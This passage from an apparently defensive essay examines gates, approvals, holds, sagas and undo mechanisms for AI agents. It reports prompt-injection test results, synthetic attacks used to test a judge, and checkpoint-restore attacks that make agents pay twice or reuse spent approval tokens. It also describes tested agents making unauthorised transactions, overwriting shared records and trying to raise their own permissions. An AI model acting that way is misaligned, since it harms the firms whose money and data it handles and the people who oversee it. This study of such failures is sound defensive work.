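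The two products' percentages aren't comparable because each company used its own test cases. Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test both products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each scenario ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the gate, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result.

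The same test is more informative about OpenAI's gate. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, so the sandbox and the reviewer together reduced successful attacks by about 70%. The attackers had tuned their methods against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

Outside testing can also improve a judge. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some that the judge missed. Anthropic changed the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the code and systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the changed judge on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across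 all these attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

### Dry runs

A gate can also preview an action's effect without applying it. If the agent is about to enter £1.50 instead of £15, a preview of the edited file would show the exact change. A rule could then reject any price that falls by more than half, and a person could notice the mistake more easily. Waghmare and Sufi checked a file-editing tool's preview option in two cases, and the original file stayed unchanged in both.

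Many tools, including the SQLite tool in the recovery experiments, don't let a gate run a change, inspect it and then cancel it. The gate can instead run the call on a copy of the system, but this shows only the effects that the copy reproduces. A test mail server can show which addresses would receive an email and what it would contain, but not whether the recipients are entitled to the information.

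ToolEmu, an earlier project that *POLAR* discusses, tests agents with emulated tools before deployment. This can expose risky behaviour without harming a real system, but the emulator's mistakes become mistakes in the test.

A gate can judge some calls from a single fact about the current state. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's judge now receives a list of unsaved changes before a command that might discard them. It also checks whether the destination is public before an upload of code. A command for a routine upload to the firm's own private store can look almost the same as one that leaks the code to a public site.

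### What happens when people approve each action

A person can in principle have all the information the other gates lack, such as what the owner meant and whether the supplier is real. But it is hard to get people to keep using that knowledge by the hundredth request of the day.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, but they may also reject plans because they prefer a different approach.

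A controlled experiment gives much stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and approving the command had no effect. Anthropic then ran auto mode's judge on the same commands.

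| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

People caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode caught 937 (89%). The share that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The table also shows that a second check may add little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and people caught only six of those. Requiring both checks would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. People would have caught about 16 of the 116 if the two checks had failed independently, so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to notice too.

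The experiment may exaggerate how badly people review commands in their own work, because the testers were in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't destroy anything they cared about. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Its engineers had earlier described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and the company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

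Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This supports the experiment's result less directly, because users chose their own mode, a language model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If auto mode's sessions were more often flagged for minor reasons, its percentage would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

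Too many permission requests can also lead users to turn off the gate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or turned off further permission requests for shell commands.

### When the agent decides whether to ask

In the permission requests above, separate software blocks the call until someone answers. OpenAI also relies on a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions for when the agent should ask for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. If the agent fails to ask, the instructions alone won't stop the purchase.

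OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the GPT-5.6 Sol model scores of 0.98 out of 1 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported tests of the same model in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. The model made an unauthorised transaction in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and in 7.4% with it.

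The newer GPT-6 Astra did better without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it. Giving Astra the policy reduced its unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% without it, 4.5% with it). These tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The results do suggest that an agent can follow a confirmation policy well when the need to ask is obvious, but still fail to ask when it misunderstands the situation, for example by thinking the owner has already authorised a payment.

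OpenAI keeps some permissions outside the model's control. According to its *Auto-review* documentation, Codex's requests to operate an application on the user's screen still go directly to the user. But the approval covers the application, so the agent may then take many different actions inside it.

### Approving one action in one state

Suppose the owner tells the agent, "Yes, pay the supplier." By the time the payment is ready, somebody may have changed the amount, a new invoice may have arrived, or a colleague may already have paid. The agent would then be making a different payment from the one the owner approved.

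*POLAR* includes an optional approval method for calls whose inverse the gate can't find. The gate searches the user's last three messages for words such as "yes", "okay" or "sure", and approves the call if any appear. A customer who wrote "okay" when the agent offered to look up a reservation could therefore appear to have approved its cancellation. The researchers hadn't validated this method, and they withheld its results because their records conflicted. The judge in Claude Code makes a subtler version of the same mistake when it treats "clean up" as permission to overwrite a shared record.

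UT Austin's slides describe how to avoid this in software that runs unattended. The agent first prepares the whole action without executing it. For the supplier's bill, it would list the payee, account number, amount and invoice. It would also list the conditions that must still hold, such as the invoice being unpaid. The software then computes a digest of this list, a short code that changes if any part of the list changes. The owner reviews the list, and her approval applies only to that digest.

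The approval also records who gave it and when it expires (after 15 minutes in the slides' example). It contains a number that works only once, so the agent can't use one approval to pay twice. Just before paying, the software recomputes the digest and checks the conditions again. If the account number has changed or a colleague has already paid the invoice, it stops and prepares a new request.

The digest and the conditions catch different problems. If the invoice has already been paid elsewhere, the digest still matches because the agent is proposing the exact payment the owner approved. Only a check of the current state will show that the payment is no longer needed.

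Strict approval creates more requests, which make people less attentive. In an example from the slides, a teacher approves a list of grades for 120 students, and one score changes before the list is published. The digest no longer matches, so the teacher must approve again. Displaying only the changed grade would make the second review easier. The slides reserve exact approval for consequential actions outside the system, such as sending emails and publishing grades. They recommend approval from two people or an emergency procedure for destroying data, and they allow routine reading and local edits to run automatically.

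The last check still leaves a brief gap before the action. A colleague could pay the supplier after the software confirms that the invoice is unpaid but before the agent's payment goes through. The firm can close this gap only if the check and the change happen in one step. A database can do this with a conditional update, such as "mark this invoice as paid if it is still unpaid", which does nothing if somebody else has already marked it. The payment itself happens at the bank, so the bank would have to recognise both requests as payments for the same invoice and reject the second.

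## Can software be given a margin of its own?

A gate usually has one chance to stop an irreversible call, but a firm can often arrange another. It can limit the loss each action can cause, delay effects before they reach anyone outside, or prepare a way to restore the earlier state or compensate afterwards. Database engineers worked out much of this, including most of the limits, decades before AI agents existed.

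### Capping each action

Suppose the small firm can afford to lose £1,000 to mistaken payments. Its bank refuses any payment from the agent above £50, and a monitor always stops the agent before it can make a ninth wrong payment. The loss is then at most 8 × £50 = £400. In general, the firm is safe as long as

c × N ≤ L

where c is the cap on one payment, N is the largest number of wrong payments that can go out before the agent stops, and L is the loss the firm can bear. With a £50 cap, the firm could survive 20 wrong payments. Without a cap, one payment could empty the account, and no margin would be large enough.

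N is harder to determine than c. If the monitor needs four minutes to react and the agent makes two payments a minute, N is eight. If the agent makes 100 payments a minute, N is 400 and the loss could reach £20,000. Other copies of the agent count too, since three copies that each make eight wrong payments lose £1,200 in total. The cap therefore needs a speed limit as well. The bank or the payment software has to enforce both, because an agent that pays the wrong people may also ignore instructions about its limits.

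N also has to be a worst case, not an average. A monitor with an independent 20% chance of noticing each wrong payment takes five payments on average to notice one, but about 1.2% of the time it will miss 20 in a row. A monitor that can't recognise a particular kind of wrong payment will miss every one of that kind.

The firm can avoid relying on the monitor by setting a total budget of £400. Once that is spent, the bank refuses every payment until the owner renews the budget. Legitimate bills use up the same budget, though, and with a £50 cap the owner will still have to pay most of her suppliers herself.

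Caps work well for money because small losses add up predictably, but they do less for disclosures. If the mail software limits the agent to one recipient per email and one customer's record per hour, a mistake exposes one customer instead of all of them, but that customer's details are still in a stranger's inbox.

### Holding an effect back

A hold creates time between the agent's decision and the commit point, when the effect reaches the outside world. The agent might work in a sandbox, save emails as drafts, put its actions in a queue, or use a mail service that waits before sending. A hold of length H helps only if

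H > time to detect + time to decide + time to cancel

Gmail's "undo send" feature can hold an email for 30 seconds. The table applies the condition to that delay, using illustrative times for an automatic monitor and for a person who needs ten minutes in total.

| | Automatic monitor | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Decide what to do | 3 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
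| Cancel the email | 2 seconds | 0.5 minutes |
| Total | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Result with a 30-second hold | Cancelled with 20 seconds to spare | Sent 9.5 minutes too early |

For this person, the 30-second hold is no better than none. The firm could lengthen it to fifteen minutes, or it could let the monitor freeze any email it flags until the person has looked at it. Freezing works well for false alarms, because the person can release harmless emails, but a harmful email that the monitor fails to flag still leaves after 30 seconds, before the person has read it.

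Some problems can be discovered only after an action takes effect. If the firm would first learn of a leak from a customer's complaint, no hold on outgoing email is long enough to catch it, because the customer can't complain about an email that is still in the queue.

The default when a hold expires matters as much as the hold's length. Gmail sends the email if nobody objects. The agent system in *Parallax* refuses an action it has referred to a person if nobody answers within 300 seconds. Our ten-minute person would miss that deadline too, but the email would stay unsent instead of going out when it shouldn't. Refusing by default seems right for irreversible actions, because a slow reviewer is then inconvenient rather than dangerous.

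In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen proposes applying holds to nearly everything an agent does. A layer of software would sit between the agent and every outside service. It would let the agent read data immediately, but would save emails as drafts, mark calendar entries as tentative and turn edits to shared documents into suggestions. Purchases and permission changes would wait for explicit approval.

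In miclchen's example, an agent spends an hour helping with recruitment and leaves 17 actions in the queue. Miclchen roughly estimates that a person would skim them in three to five minutes, but nobody has measured how many mistakes such a reviewer would catch. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, although they were approving commands one at a time, not reviewing a finished batch.

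A draft can also reach people before anyone reviews it, for example if the calendar service notifies guests about tentative events. The firm has to check where each service's commit point is, because it may come earlier than the word "draft" suggests.

### Why databases make some outputs wait

The reasoning behind holds goes back at least to *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981). A transaction is a group of actions that must either all take effect or have no effect at all. For example, a transfer between two bank accounts should not debit one account without crediting the other. The transaction commits when the system decides to keep the effects of the whole group. If something goes wrong before then, the transaction aborts and the system has to remove its effects.

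Gray sorted actions by whether they need to be undone and whether the system can undo them. Nobody needs to undo "unprotected" actions, such as writing to a temporary file. The system can and must undo "protected" actions, such as changing a database record, so it first writes the old value to a log. It can't undo "real" actions, and his examples are a cash dispenser and the control surfaces of an aircraft. He illustrated the difference with the myth of Theseus, who laid a string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string served as a log that let him undo his entry, but it couldn't undo his killing of the Minotaur.

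Gray's rule for real actions was to delay them until the transaction commits. The system writes "dispense £100" to its log, finishes everything that could still fail, commits, and only then releases the cash. If the machine crashes after the commit, it reads the log when it restarts and completes the outstanding actions. Each action has a number, so the system can discard duplicates and avoid paying the customer twice.

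Crash recovery has a closely related difficulty called the output commit problem, which Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues discuss in a 2002 survey of rollback recovery. A program saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of its state, and returns to it after a crash. If the program sent a message after saving the checkpoint, the recipient has a message that the restored program has no record of sending. Before sending anything to the outside world, the program therefore has to save enough information to guarantee that it will never need to return to a point before the message.

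In both cases, the system holds back an irreversible output until it has confirmed that the transaction will stand or that the program's state will survive a crash. Neither check establishes that the output is right, so a transaction that pays the wrong supplier can still commit. Gray noted that even on a flawless system, at least one transaction in 100 would fail because of a data-entry or authorisation error, and that figure excludes errors that don't stop a transaction. A database can detect when it has finished writing its log, but a firm has no comparable signal that an email in the queue is safe to send.

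### Moving the gate to the commit point

A person or program still has to decide which held actions to release. Staging, which means preparing an action's effects without releasing them, therefore moves the gate from the tool call to the commit point. If the reviewer misses 10% of harmful emails, those emails will still go out, however long they sat in the queue.

The later check can cover much more. A gate on each call might approve two payments an hour apart, while a reviewer at the commit point would see both and could notice that they are for the same invoice. She also sees the final text of each email, with its attachments and recipients. If the agent wrote the wrong price in its first draft and corrected it in the third, a gate on each edit might have raised an alarm, but the reviewer has no error left to stop.

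For software, the commit point can come after a trial run. A coding agent can change a private copy of a program and run the tests there, so the reviewer can check what the new version does as well as read its code. miclchen compares staging with the way developers write whatever they like on a separate branch, which a colleague reviews before it joins the main version.

miclchen's scheme also illustrates, perhaps unintentionally, that staging doesn't change what the final step is. Its rules require explicit approval for a message to anyone outside the organisation, yet the recruitment example puts eight replies to job candidates in the ordinary queue as drafts. Both make sense if they describe different steps. Writing the draft is harmless and easy to delete. Sending it is as irreversible as ever, and approving a batch of 17 actions with one click is a weak check on that step.

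### What waiting costs

The simplest drawback of holding emails is delay. An email that the agent writes at two o'clock might not go out until three, when somebody reviews the queue. That hardly matters for a price announcement, but if the agent has to exchange four emails with a supplier and each waits ten minutes, the hold adds 40 minutes.

Waiting also lets information go out of date. Suppose the agent drafts an email at two o'clock giving a price of £15, and the owner raises the price to £16 at half past two, while the email is still on hold. Customers will receive the wrong price, though it would have been right if the email had gone out immediately. The software therefore has to recheck the relevant facts at release, just as it does for a payment that somebody approved earlier.

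The agent can also end up with wrong information about what has happened. If the software reports a queued email as sent, the agent may write a second one that refers to it, and the customer may get the second before the first. If the reviewer then rejects the first, everything that built on it needs redoing. If the software instead reports the email as pending, the agent has to plan for both approval and rejection. Five independent pending actions have 32 possible combinations of these outcomes.

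Some work can't proceed on drafts, because the next step depends on a real reply. If the agent needs to know whether a supplier has blue paint in stock, a question held in the outbox won't get an answer. A simulator could invent one, but the firm still wouldn't know whether the paint was in stock. miclchen argues that staging doesn't reduce an agent's autonomy, since the agent does the same thinking and planning as before. That is true of a batch of announcements, but much less true of a negotiation, where the agent needs each reply to plan its next message.

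### Compensating for work that could not wait

Gray found the same limit in the work of a human travel agent. To arrange a trip, she negotiates with airlines, hotels and car-hire firms. Each booking is complete for the company that takes it, so she can't hold them all back until the end or erase one if the customer changes his mind. She has to make a further transaction, such as a cancellation. Gray suggested that after each booking, the software should record which compensating transaction would reverse it and the details needed to run it. If all else failed, that transaction could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

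Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed this approach for long database jobs, which kept hold of records that shorter jobs needed. They split a long job into a sequence of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and other work could run in between. They called the sequence a saga. Either every transaction in it succeeds, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done. If the fourth transaction fails, the system runs

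C₃, C₂, C₁

where C₃ compensates for T₃, and so on. T₄ needs no compensation because each transaction is all-or-nothing, so the failed one left nothing behind.

In a saga, each step's effect becomes visible to others as soon as the step finishes. Suppose a saga books a hotel's last room, the hotel turns away another guest, and the saga then cancels the booking. The room is free again, but the other guest has gone somewhere else.

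A step that has no compensation must come last, after everything that could still fail. If the firm's agent takes a payment, reserves the stock and then confirms the order by email, a failed reservation only requires a refund. If it sends the email first, the customer has a confirmation for goods that the firm may not have. So even a saga has to delay some output. Two steps without compensation can't both go last, so the agent must either be sure that the second can't fail or accept that the first may turn out to have been a mistake.

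The order of the other steps affects the cost. If a flight carries a £100 cancellation fee and the hotel can be cancelled for free, the agent should book the hotel first. If the flight then falls through, the firm can cancel the hotel and pay nothing. Booking the flight first would risk the £100 fee.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply sagas to groups of language-model agents. In their main example, agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget, and a person approves the plan. The system then makes five bookings in order, each paired with a cancellation. It records, outside the models, what it has done, which bookings depend on which, and the details needed to cancel them. Separate validation agents check each step, and a failed check can trigger the cancellations.

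The external record seems to be the most useful part. In one test, a traffic alert arrived at 1 p.m., partway through a plan to collect wedding guests from an airport. DeepSeek's R1 model then had the driver, Pat, set off for the airport, although Pat had already been there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of its past like this could forget a booking or cancel one it never made.

The tests provide little evidence about compensation because Chang and Geng used four planning problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, and no system booked or cancelled anything. They state that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but by their own description GPT-o1 produced a feasible schedule. It had Pat's drive back from the airport taking 100 minutes, which matches Chang and Geng's formula for a journey interrupted by traffic (10 minutes already driven, plus three times the remaining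 30). Their summary comparison rates SagaLLM with words such as "always" and "guaranteed" and gives no success rates.

Sagas also assume that somebody wrote the compensations in advance. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when a language model makes up the steps as it goes. The firm could write a compensation for each tool beforehand, but a single tool may cause errors that need different remedies, such as a wrong price and a leaked account number.

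### Undoing changes that others have built on

One agent task may edit a local file, add a row to a database and call a web service, and no single undo covers all of these. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that every system records with its changes. To abort the task, the software would restore saved versions where a system keeps them and run compensating actions where it doesn't. The paper presents this as a vision with open research problems, such as how to abort one agent's work without undoing another's.

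Gray described a solution to that problem for numbers. Suppose the firm has 100 tins of paint, the agent's order takes 5 and a colleague then sells 10, leaving 85. If the agent's order was a mistake, restoring the old value would put the stock at 100 and erase the colleague's sale. If the log records the change instead of the old value, the software can add 5 back and get the correct 90. This works because additions and subtractions, like edits to separate paragraphs, give the same result in any order. Gray wrote that no one knew how far the trick would generalise.

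Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that relies on undo to let agents repair cloud services without human help. It gives every state of the service a severity score

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × lost capacity

where the weights w are positive and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Before a repair, the system records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score afterwards is no higher than before, the repair stands. Otherwise an undo agent works back through a stack of recorded changes, starting with the latest, and restores the earlier state.

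The system rejects any command that cannot be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Only one of its agents can change the service at a time, so no other agent's work interferes with the undo.

Chen and colleagues prove from these rules that severity is never higher after a repair than it was when the failure began, provided that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. They acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult in practice, particularly for outside interactions. The proof also covers only the states before and after a repair. In one of their examples, a faulty update raises the score from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. They call the values in between hidden because the other agents don't act on them. The service's customers might well notice the disruption, though, and restoring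 the settings won't bring back an order that failed in the meantime. The score also doesn't cover everything a firm cares about. A change that exposed customer data without slowing the service might not raise it.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo on 13 simulated failures, using the GPT-4o model.

| Version | Failures repaired, of 13 | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo each failed attempt, then retry | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
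| Retry without undoing | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying helped very little unless the system first cleaned up after the failed attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but six more repairs is a large difference, and a plausible reason is that a botched repair leaves the next one with more to fix. The table counts repairs but does not measure harm avoided. On a second set of 18 problems, the system repaired half. In eight cases it benefited from a quirk of the test, because restarting the failed component made the simulated fault disappear. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of this and other work, found that evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds, with one production study of agent applications.

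*Parallax* combines saved copies with a strict gate. The language model runs in a process that has no access to files, the network or any tool. It can only send proposals to a separate program, which checks each one and makes any saved copy before acting. To test the checks, the researcher sent harmful calls straight to that program, as if an attacker had taken over the model completely. With its default settings, the program blocked all but three of 280 attacks (98.9%). This result doesn't show how often the saved copies would restore what those three destroyed. *Parallax* recommends that a person approve emails and other actions with outside effects beforehand.

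### When restoring the agent repeats the action

Restoring a checkpoint can cause harm. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to a man named Bob. The agent generates a random reference number, and the bank makes the payment. The agent then asks Bob's server to confirm receipt, and the server returns a malformed answer that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent does not remember paying, so it pays again with a new reference number. Bob has now received $1,000, and if he controls the server, he can get more payments by sending more malformed answers.

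Banks and other services guard against duplicates by ignoring a second request with the same reference, much as Gray's numbered actions did. This works for ordinary programs because they send an identical request when they retry, but a language model writes the request again and may change it. Zheng and colleagues note that tiny rounding differences in the hardware can cause such changes even when the model's settings remove deliberate randomness.

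In the researchers' test, all ten restored runs paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The bank was simulated, the agent used one model (Qwen3-32B), and the researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment, where a restore would do the most damage. With only ten restored runs, the true rate of double payment could be as low as about 74%. Users have reported related faults in all 12 agent frameworks the researchers surveyed, including repeated emails in one and repeated charges in another. Google warns in its framework's documentation that rewinding an agent doesn't undo outside effects.

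A restored agent can also recover an approval that it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data and gives the agent a single-use token. An employee lets the agent delete the data, rewinds the agent to just before the deletion, and tells it to delete Bob's data with the same token. This worked in both of the researchers' attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. The single-use approvals described earlier therefore depend on a record that doesn't change when the agent is rewound.

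Zheng and colleagues propose a program that sits in front of the tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If the new call means the same as an old one, the program returns the recorded answer without repeating the action. If the new call differs in substance, such as in the recipient, the program blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. If the call reuses a spent token, the program reports this to the agent.

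They had not built this program when they published the design, so nobody knows how often the small model would be wrong. It would be another gate that relies on judgement, and an attacker could try to fool it. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) takes a more formal approach. It defines what a correct restart has to guarantee, checks the definition by machine and tests five frameworks against it. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) says neither project is a comprehensive security analysis.

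A simpler remedy might prevent many duplicate payments. The firm's software, not the language model, could create each payment's reference from details such as the supplier's name and the invoice number. If a restored agent tried to pay the same invoice again, it would send the same reference, and the bank could recognise it. For this to work, the bank has to keep its records for at least as long as somebody might restore the agent.

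## What should an agent fall back on when an action is refused?

When a monitor overrides a vehicle's primary controller, a backup takes over and may brake the vehicle to a stop, but when a gate refuses a tool call, usually nothing happens. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) points out that doing nothing can itself be dangerous. For example, if an AI system refuses to steer a car that is speeding toward an obstacle, the refusal causes a crash.

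Doing nothing is safe if the firm could stay in its present state indefinitely. This is true of most of the small firm's calls. If a price announcement isn't sent, for example, customers still have the old prices. Baheri and Wei assume in designing their filter that the agent can always halt safely, provided it hasn't already caused harm. Under this assumption, a filter that permits only halting has zero risk, and they call it "safe and useless". But halting isn't always safe, even in some ordinary office work.

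### A half-finished migration and a payment deadline

Suppose the firm asks its agent to move its orders to a new database. The agent copies the existing orders, switches the website to save new orders in the new database, switches the warehouse's software to read from it, and then deletes the old database. If the gate refuses the deletion, the firm pays for some extra storage. If it refuses the warehouse switch, the website keeps taking orders that don't reach the warehouse. At 20 orders an hour, a refusal at six in the evening leaves 300 unpacked orders by nine the next morning.

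The gate may have been right to refuse that call, which might have contained the wrong database address. But it should have flagged the problem before the agent redirected the website.

A deadline can make refusal costly even if the agent hasn't started anything. Suppose a £900 bill is due at five o'clock, the late fee is £100, and the bill has probability p of being fraudulent, in which case the money can't be recovered. The expected loss is 900p from paying and 100(1 − p) from refusing, and these are equal when p is 0.1. If the gate refuses when p is only 0.05, it saves an expected £45 but costs an expected £95.

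The late fee is a limited cost, but refusing a call can also have effects that cannot be undone. If the bill is an insurance premium and the cover lapses at five, a fire that night could cost the firm far more than £900, and the firm could not buy cover for it afterwards.

*SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of ways that agents' work goes wrong, includes a related fault called "stopping too early", in which an agent ends a task before completing every step, even though nothing has visibly failed. It recommends writing down what the finished task looks like and checking the whole system against that description. The same check would be useful after a refusal, because it would show that the warehouse is still reading the old database.

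### Five responses to a refusal

| Response | Migration stopped before the warehouse step | Suspicious bill due at five |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and stop | Unseen orders accumulate | £100 fee if the bill is genuine |
| Hold the call | Unseen orders accumulate until somebody releases it | Works if somebody releases it before five |
| Ask a person | Works if somebody is available that evening | Works if somebody answers before five |
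| Finish the safe remainder | Email the new orders to the warehouse staff | Pay the other bills and report this one |
| Unwind | Point the website back at the old database and copy the new orders across | Nothing to unwind |

After a refusal, an agent can choose another action and may still complete the task. In Baheri and Wei's file-system test, the agent had to obtain confirmation before changing a live system. Without the filter, Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, succeeded in only 3.3% of its runs because it tried to raise its own permissions before getting confirmation. With the filter, the software refused that call and prompted the model to choose again. The model then often obtained confirmation, and its success rate rose to 38.7%. An even smaller model started every run with the forbidden call and never completed the task, but it always halted safely.

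None of the 1,050 filtered runs, across seven controllers, caused harm. However, the test was designed so that halting a task did no harm. If halting halfway through a migration had a 30% chance of causing harm, the filter could no longer score a halt as zero risk. It might then have to refuse the first redirection instead.

If a call is held, somebody has to remember it. *OptionWorld* (2026), which tests language models as long-term personal assistants, found two opposite errors. Some assistants left a temporary block in place and missed the chance to retry, while others repeated steps they had already completed. In one run, an assistant using Google's Gemini carried out an operation on day 6, got confirmation on day 7, and tried to reuse the same authorisation on days 7, 9 and 13. The test environment rejected the repeats, but a bank might not.

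Researchers increasingly want agents to finish whatever is still safe. The scoring instructions in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) require the agent to complete every safe step, refuse the conflicting one and report the exact conflict. The agent may not avoid the conflict by changing the user's request, such as the target of a transfer. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, also counts this partial completion as a proper way to abstain. Both are scoring rules and don't measure how often agents succeed.

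It can also be hard to tell which steps are still safe. If the gate refuses the edit to the price list, the agent can still pay the supplier, but it shouldn't send the email announcing the new prices. A gate that checked the email separately would have no reason to stop it.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats recovery as a decision about which safe state to reach as well as how to get there, and an agent unwinding its work faces the same decision. In the migration, the agent could point the website back at the old database or find another way to connect the warehouse to the new one. The first option abandons the evening's work, and the second leaves the firm relying on a step that the gate has just refused.

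The steps that undo a task are also tool calls, so the gate might refuse them. Reversing a live website's redirect, for example, looks as risky as making it. Vehicles avoid this problem because engineers verify the backup in advance, so its commands don't need the monitor's approval. Before the agent starts, the firm could similarly approve the calls that would reverse the migration, much as a saga pairs each step with a compensating action that undoes it.

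### How long a plan stays recoverable

The agent can stop the migration at any point while it is copying orders. Once it has redirected the website, it can't safely stop until it has redirected the warehouse too. It can still reverse the migration until it deletes the old database. A sensible gate would therefore check both redirections together, before the agent makes either. If the agent commits to its plan in advance, checking them together gives the plan a margin that no single call has.

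A plan can also become unrecoverable without any obviously dangerous call. In one of Pandya and colleagues' tests, an agent has to get a shopping cart under $50 before checkout and can remove only a few items. Suppose the cart contains items costing $25, $25, $20, $10 and $5, totaling $85, and the agent can remove two. Removing both $25 items brings the total to $35. If the agent removes the $5 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $55.

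Removing an item can make a cart cheaper but leave the agent with too few removals to meet its budget. A gate that checked only whether each removal was harmless would allow this. To catch the mistake, a monitor has to track the number of removals left as well as the cart's total price.

If a gate could refuse the checkout, the customer would keep her money and the bad removal would only be a nuisance. But in the test, checkout happens at a fixed time, so the agent has to fix the cart before then.

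### Learned reset and recovery policies

Robotics researchers had already tried to teach machines to avoid situations they couldn't undo. A robot trained with reinforcement learning learns by trial and error, and may need thousands of trials. If it pushes an object off the table, training stops until a person puts the object back.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies (rules for choosing actions) together. The forward policy learned the task, and the reset policy learned to return everything to the starting position. Before each forward action, the software estimated how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the estimate was below a threshold, the software cancelled the action and the reset policy took over. In the simplest case, where a successful reset scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, the estimate is the probability that the reset will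 succeed.

In simulation, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a target with half as many manual resets as the standard method, but it learned somewhat more slowly. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and performed better in the end, because it wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the time needed to solve the task.

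The estimates were unreliable in unfamiliar situations, so the researchers trained a group of networks, typically 20, and used the spread of their estimates to measure uncertainty. With a single network, the robot arm didn't learn the task and still needed many manual resets. The method also couldn't learn to avoid a danger until it had met that danger or a similar one. That is acceptable with a puck, but an agent shouldn't have to leak customers' details to learn to avoid leaks. Baheri and Wei's filter avoids this by blocking any call that could lead to harm and isn't covered by its logs.

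*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) reduced the problem by starting with recorded examples of accidents, some of which people had staged under supervision. A network learned from these examples to estimate the risk that an action would lead to a violation. If the risk was too high, a separate recovery policy took over. It only had to reach a nearby safe state, which is often much easier than returning to the start.

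They compared the method with five others in six simulated tasks and on a real surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. They reported that its trade-off between task successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation, and three times better on the robot.

Later work let agents ask for help. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) set out a framework in which outside help might come only once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, and agents could request it if they might get stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trained agents to avoid irreversible states and to call a person if they entered one anyway. Related methods now work on much more complicated machines. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), learned filters have kept a four-legged robot upright while people pulled hard on it.

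### From robots to language models

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes using the same approach for AI systems that talk to people. In its example, a child asks a chatbot how to make a snack. If the chatbot says to take a bowl, nothing bad happens immediately, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that looks ahead would change the advice to "a microwave-safe bowl" before the child picks one.

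The state here is the AI model's internal representation of the conversation, including whatever it implies about the person and the world, whereas a car's state is mostly position and speed. The filter has the same parts as Simplex, but its monitor has to consider every response the person might plausibly make, including the worst.

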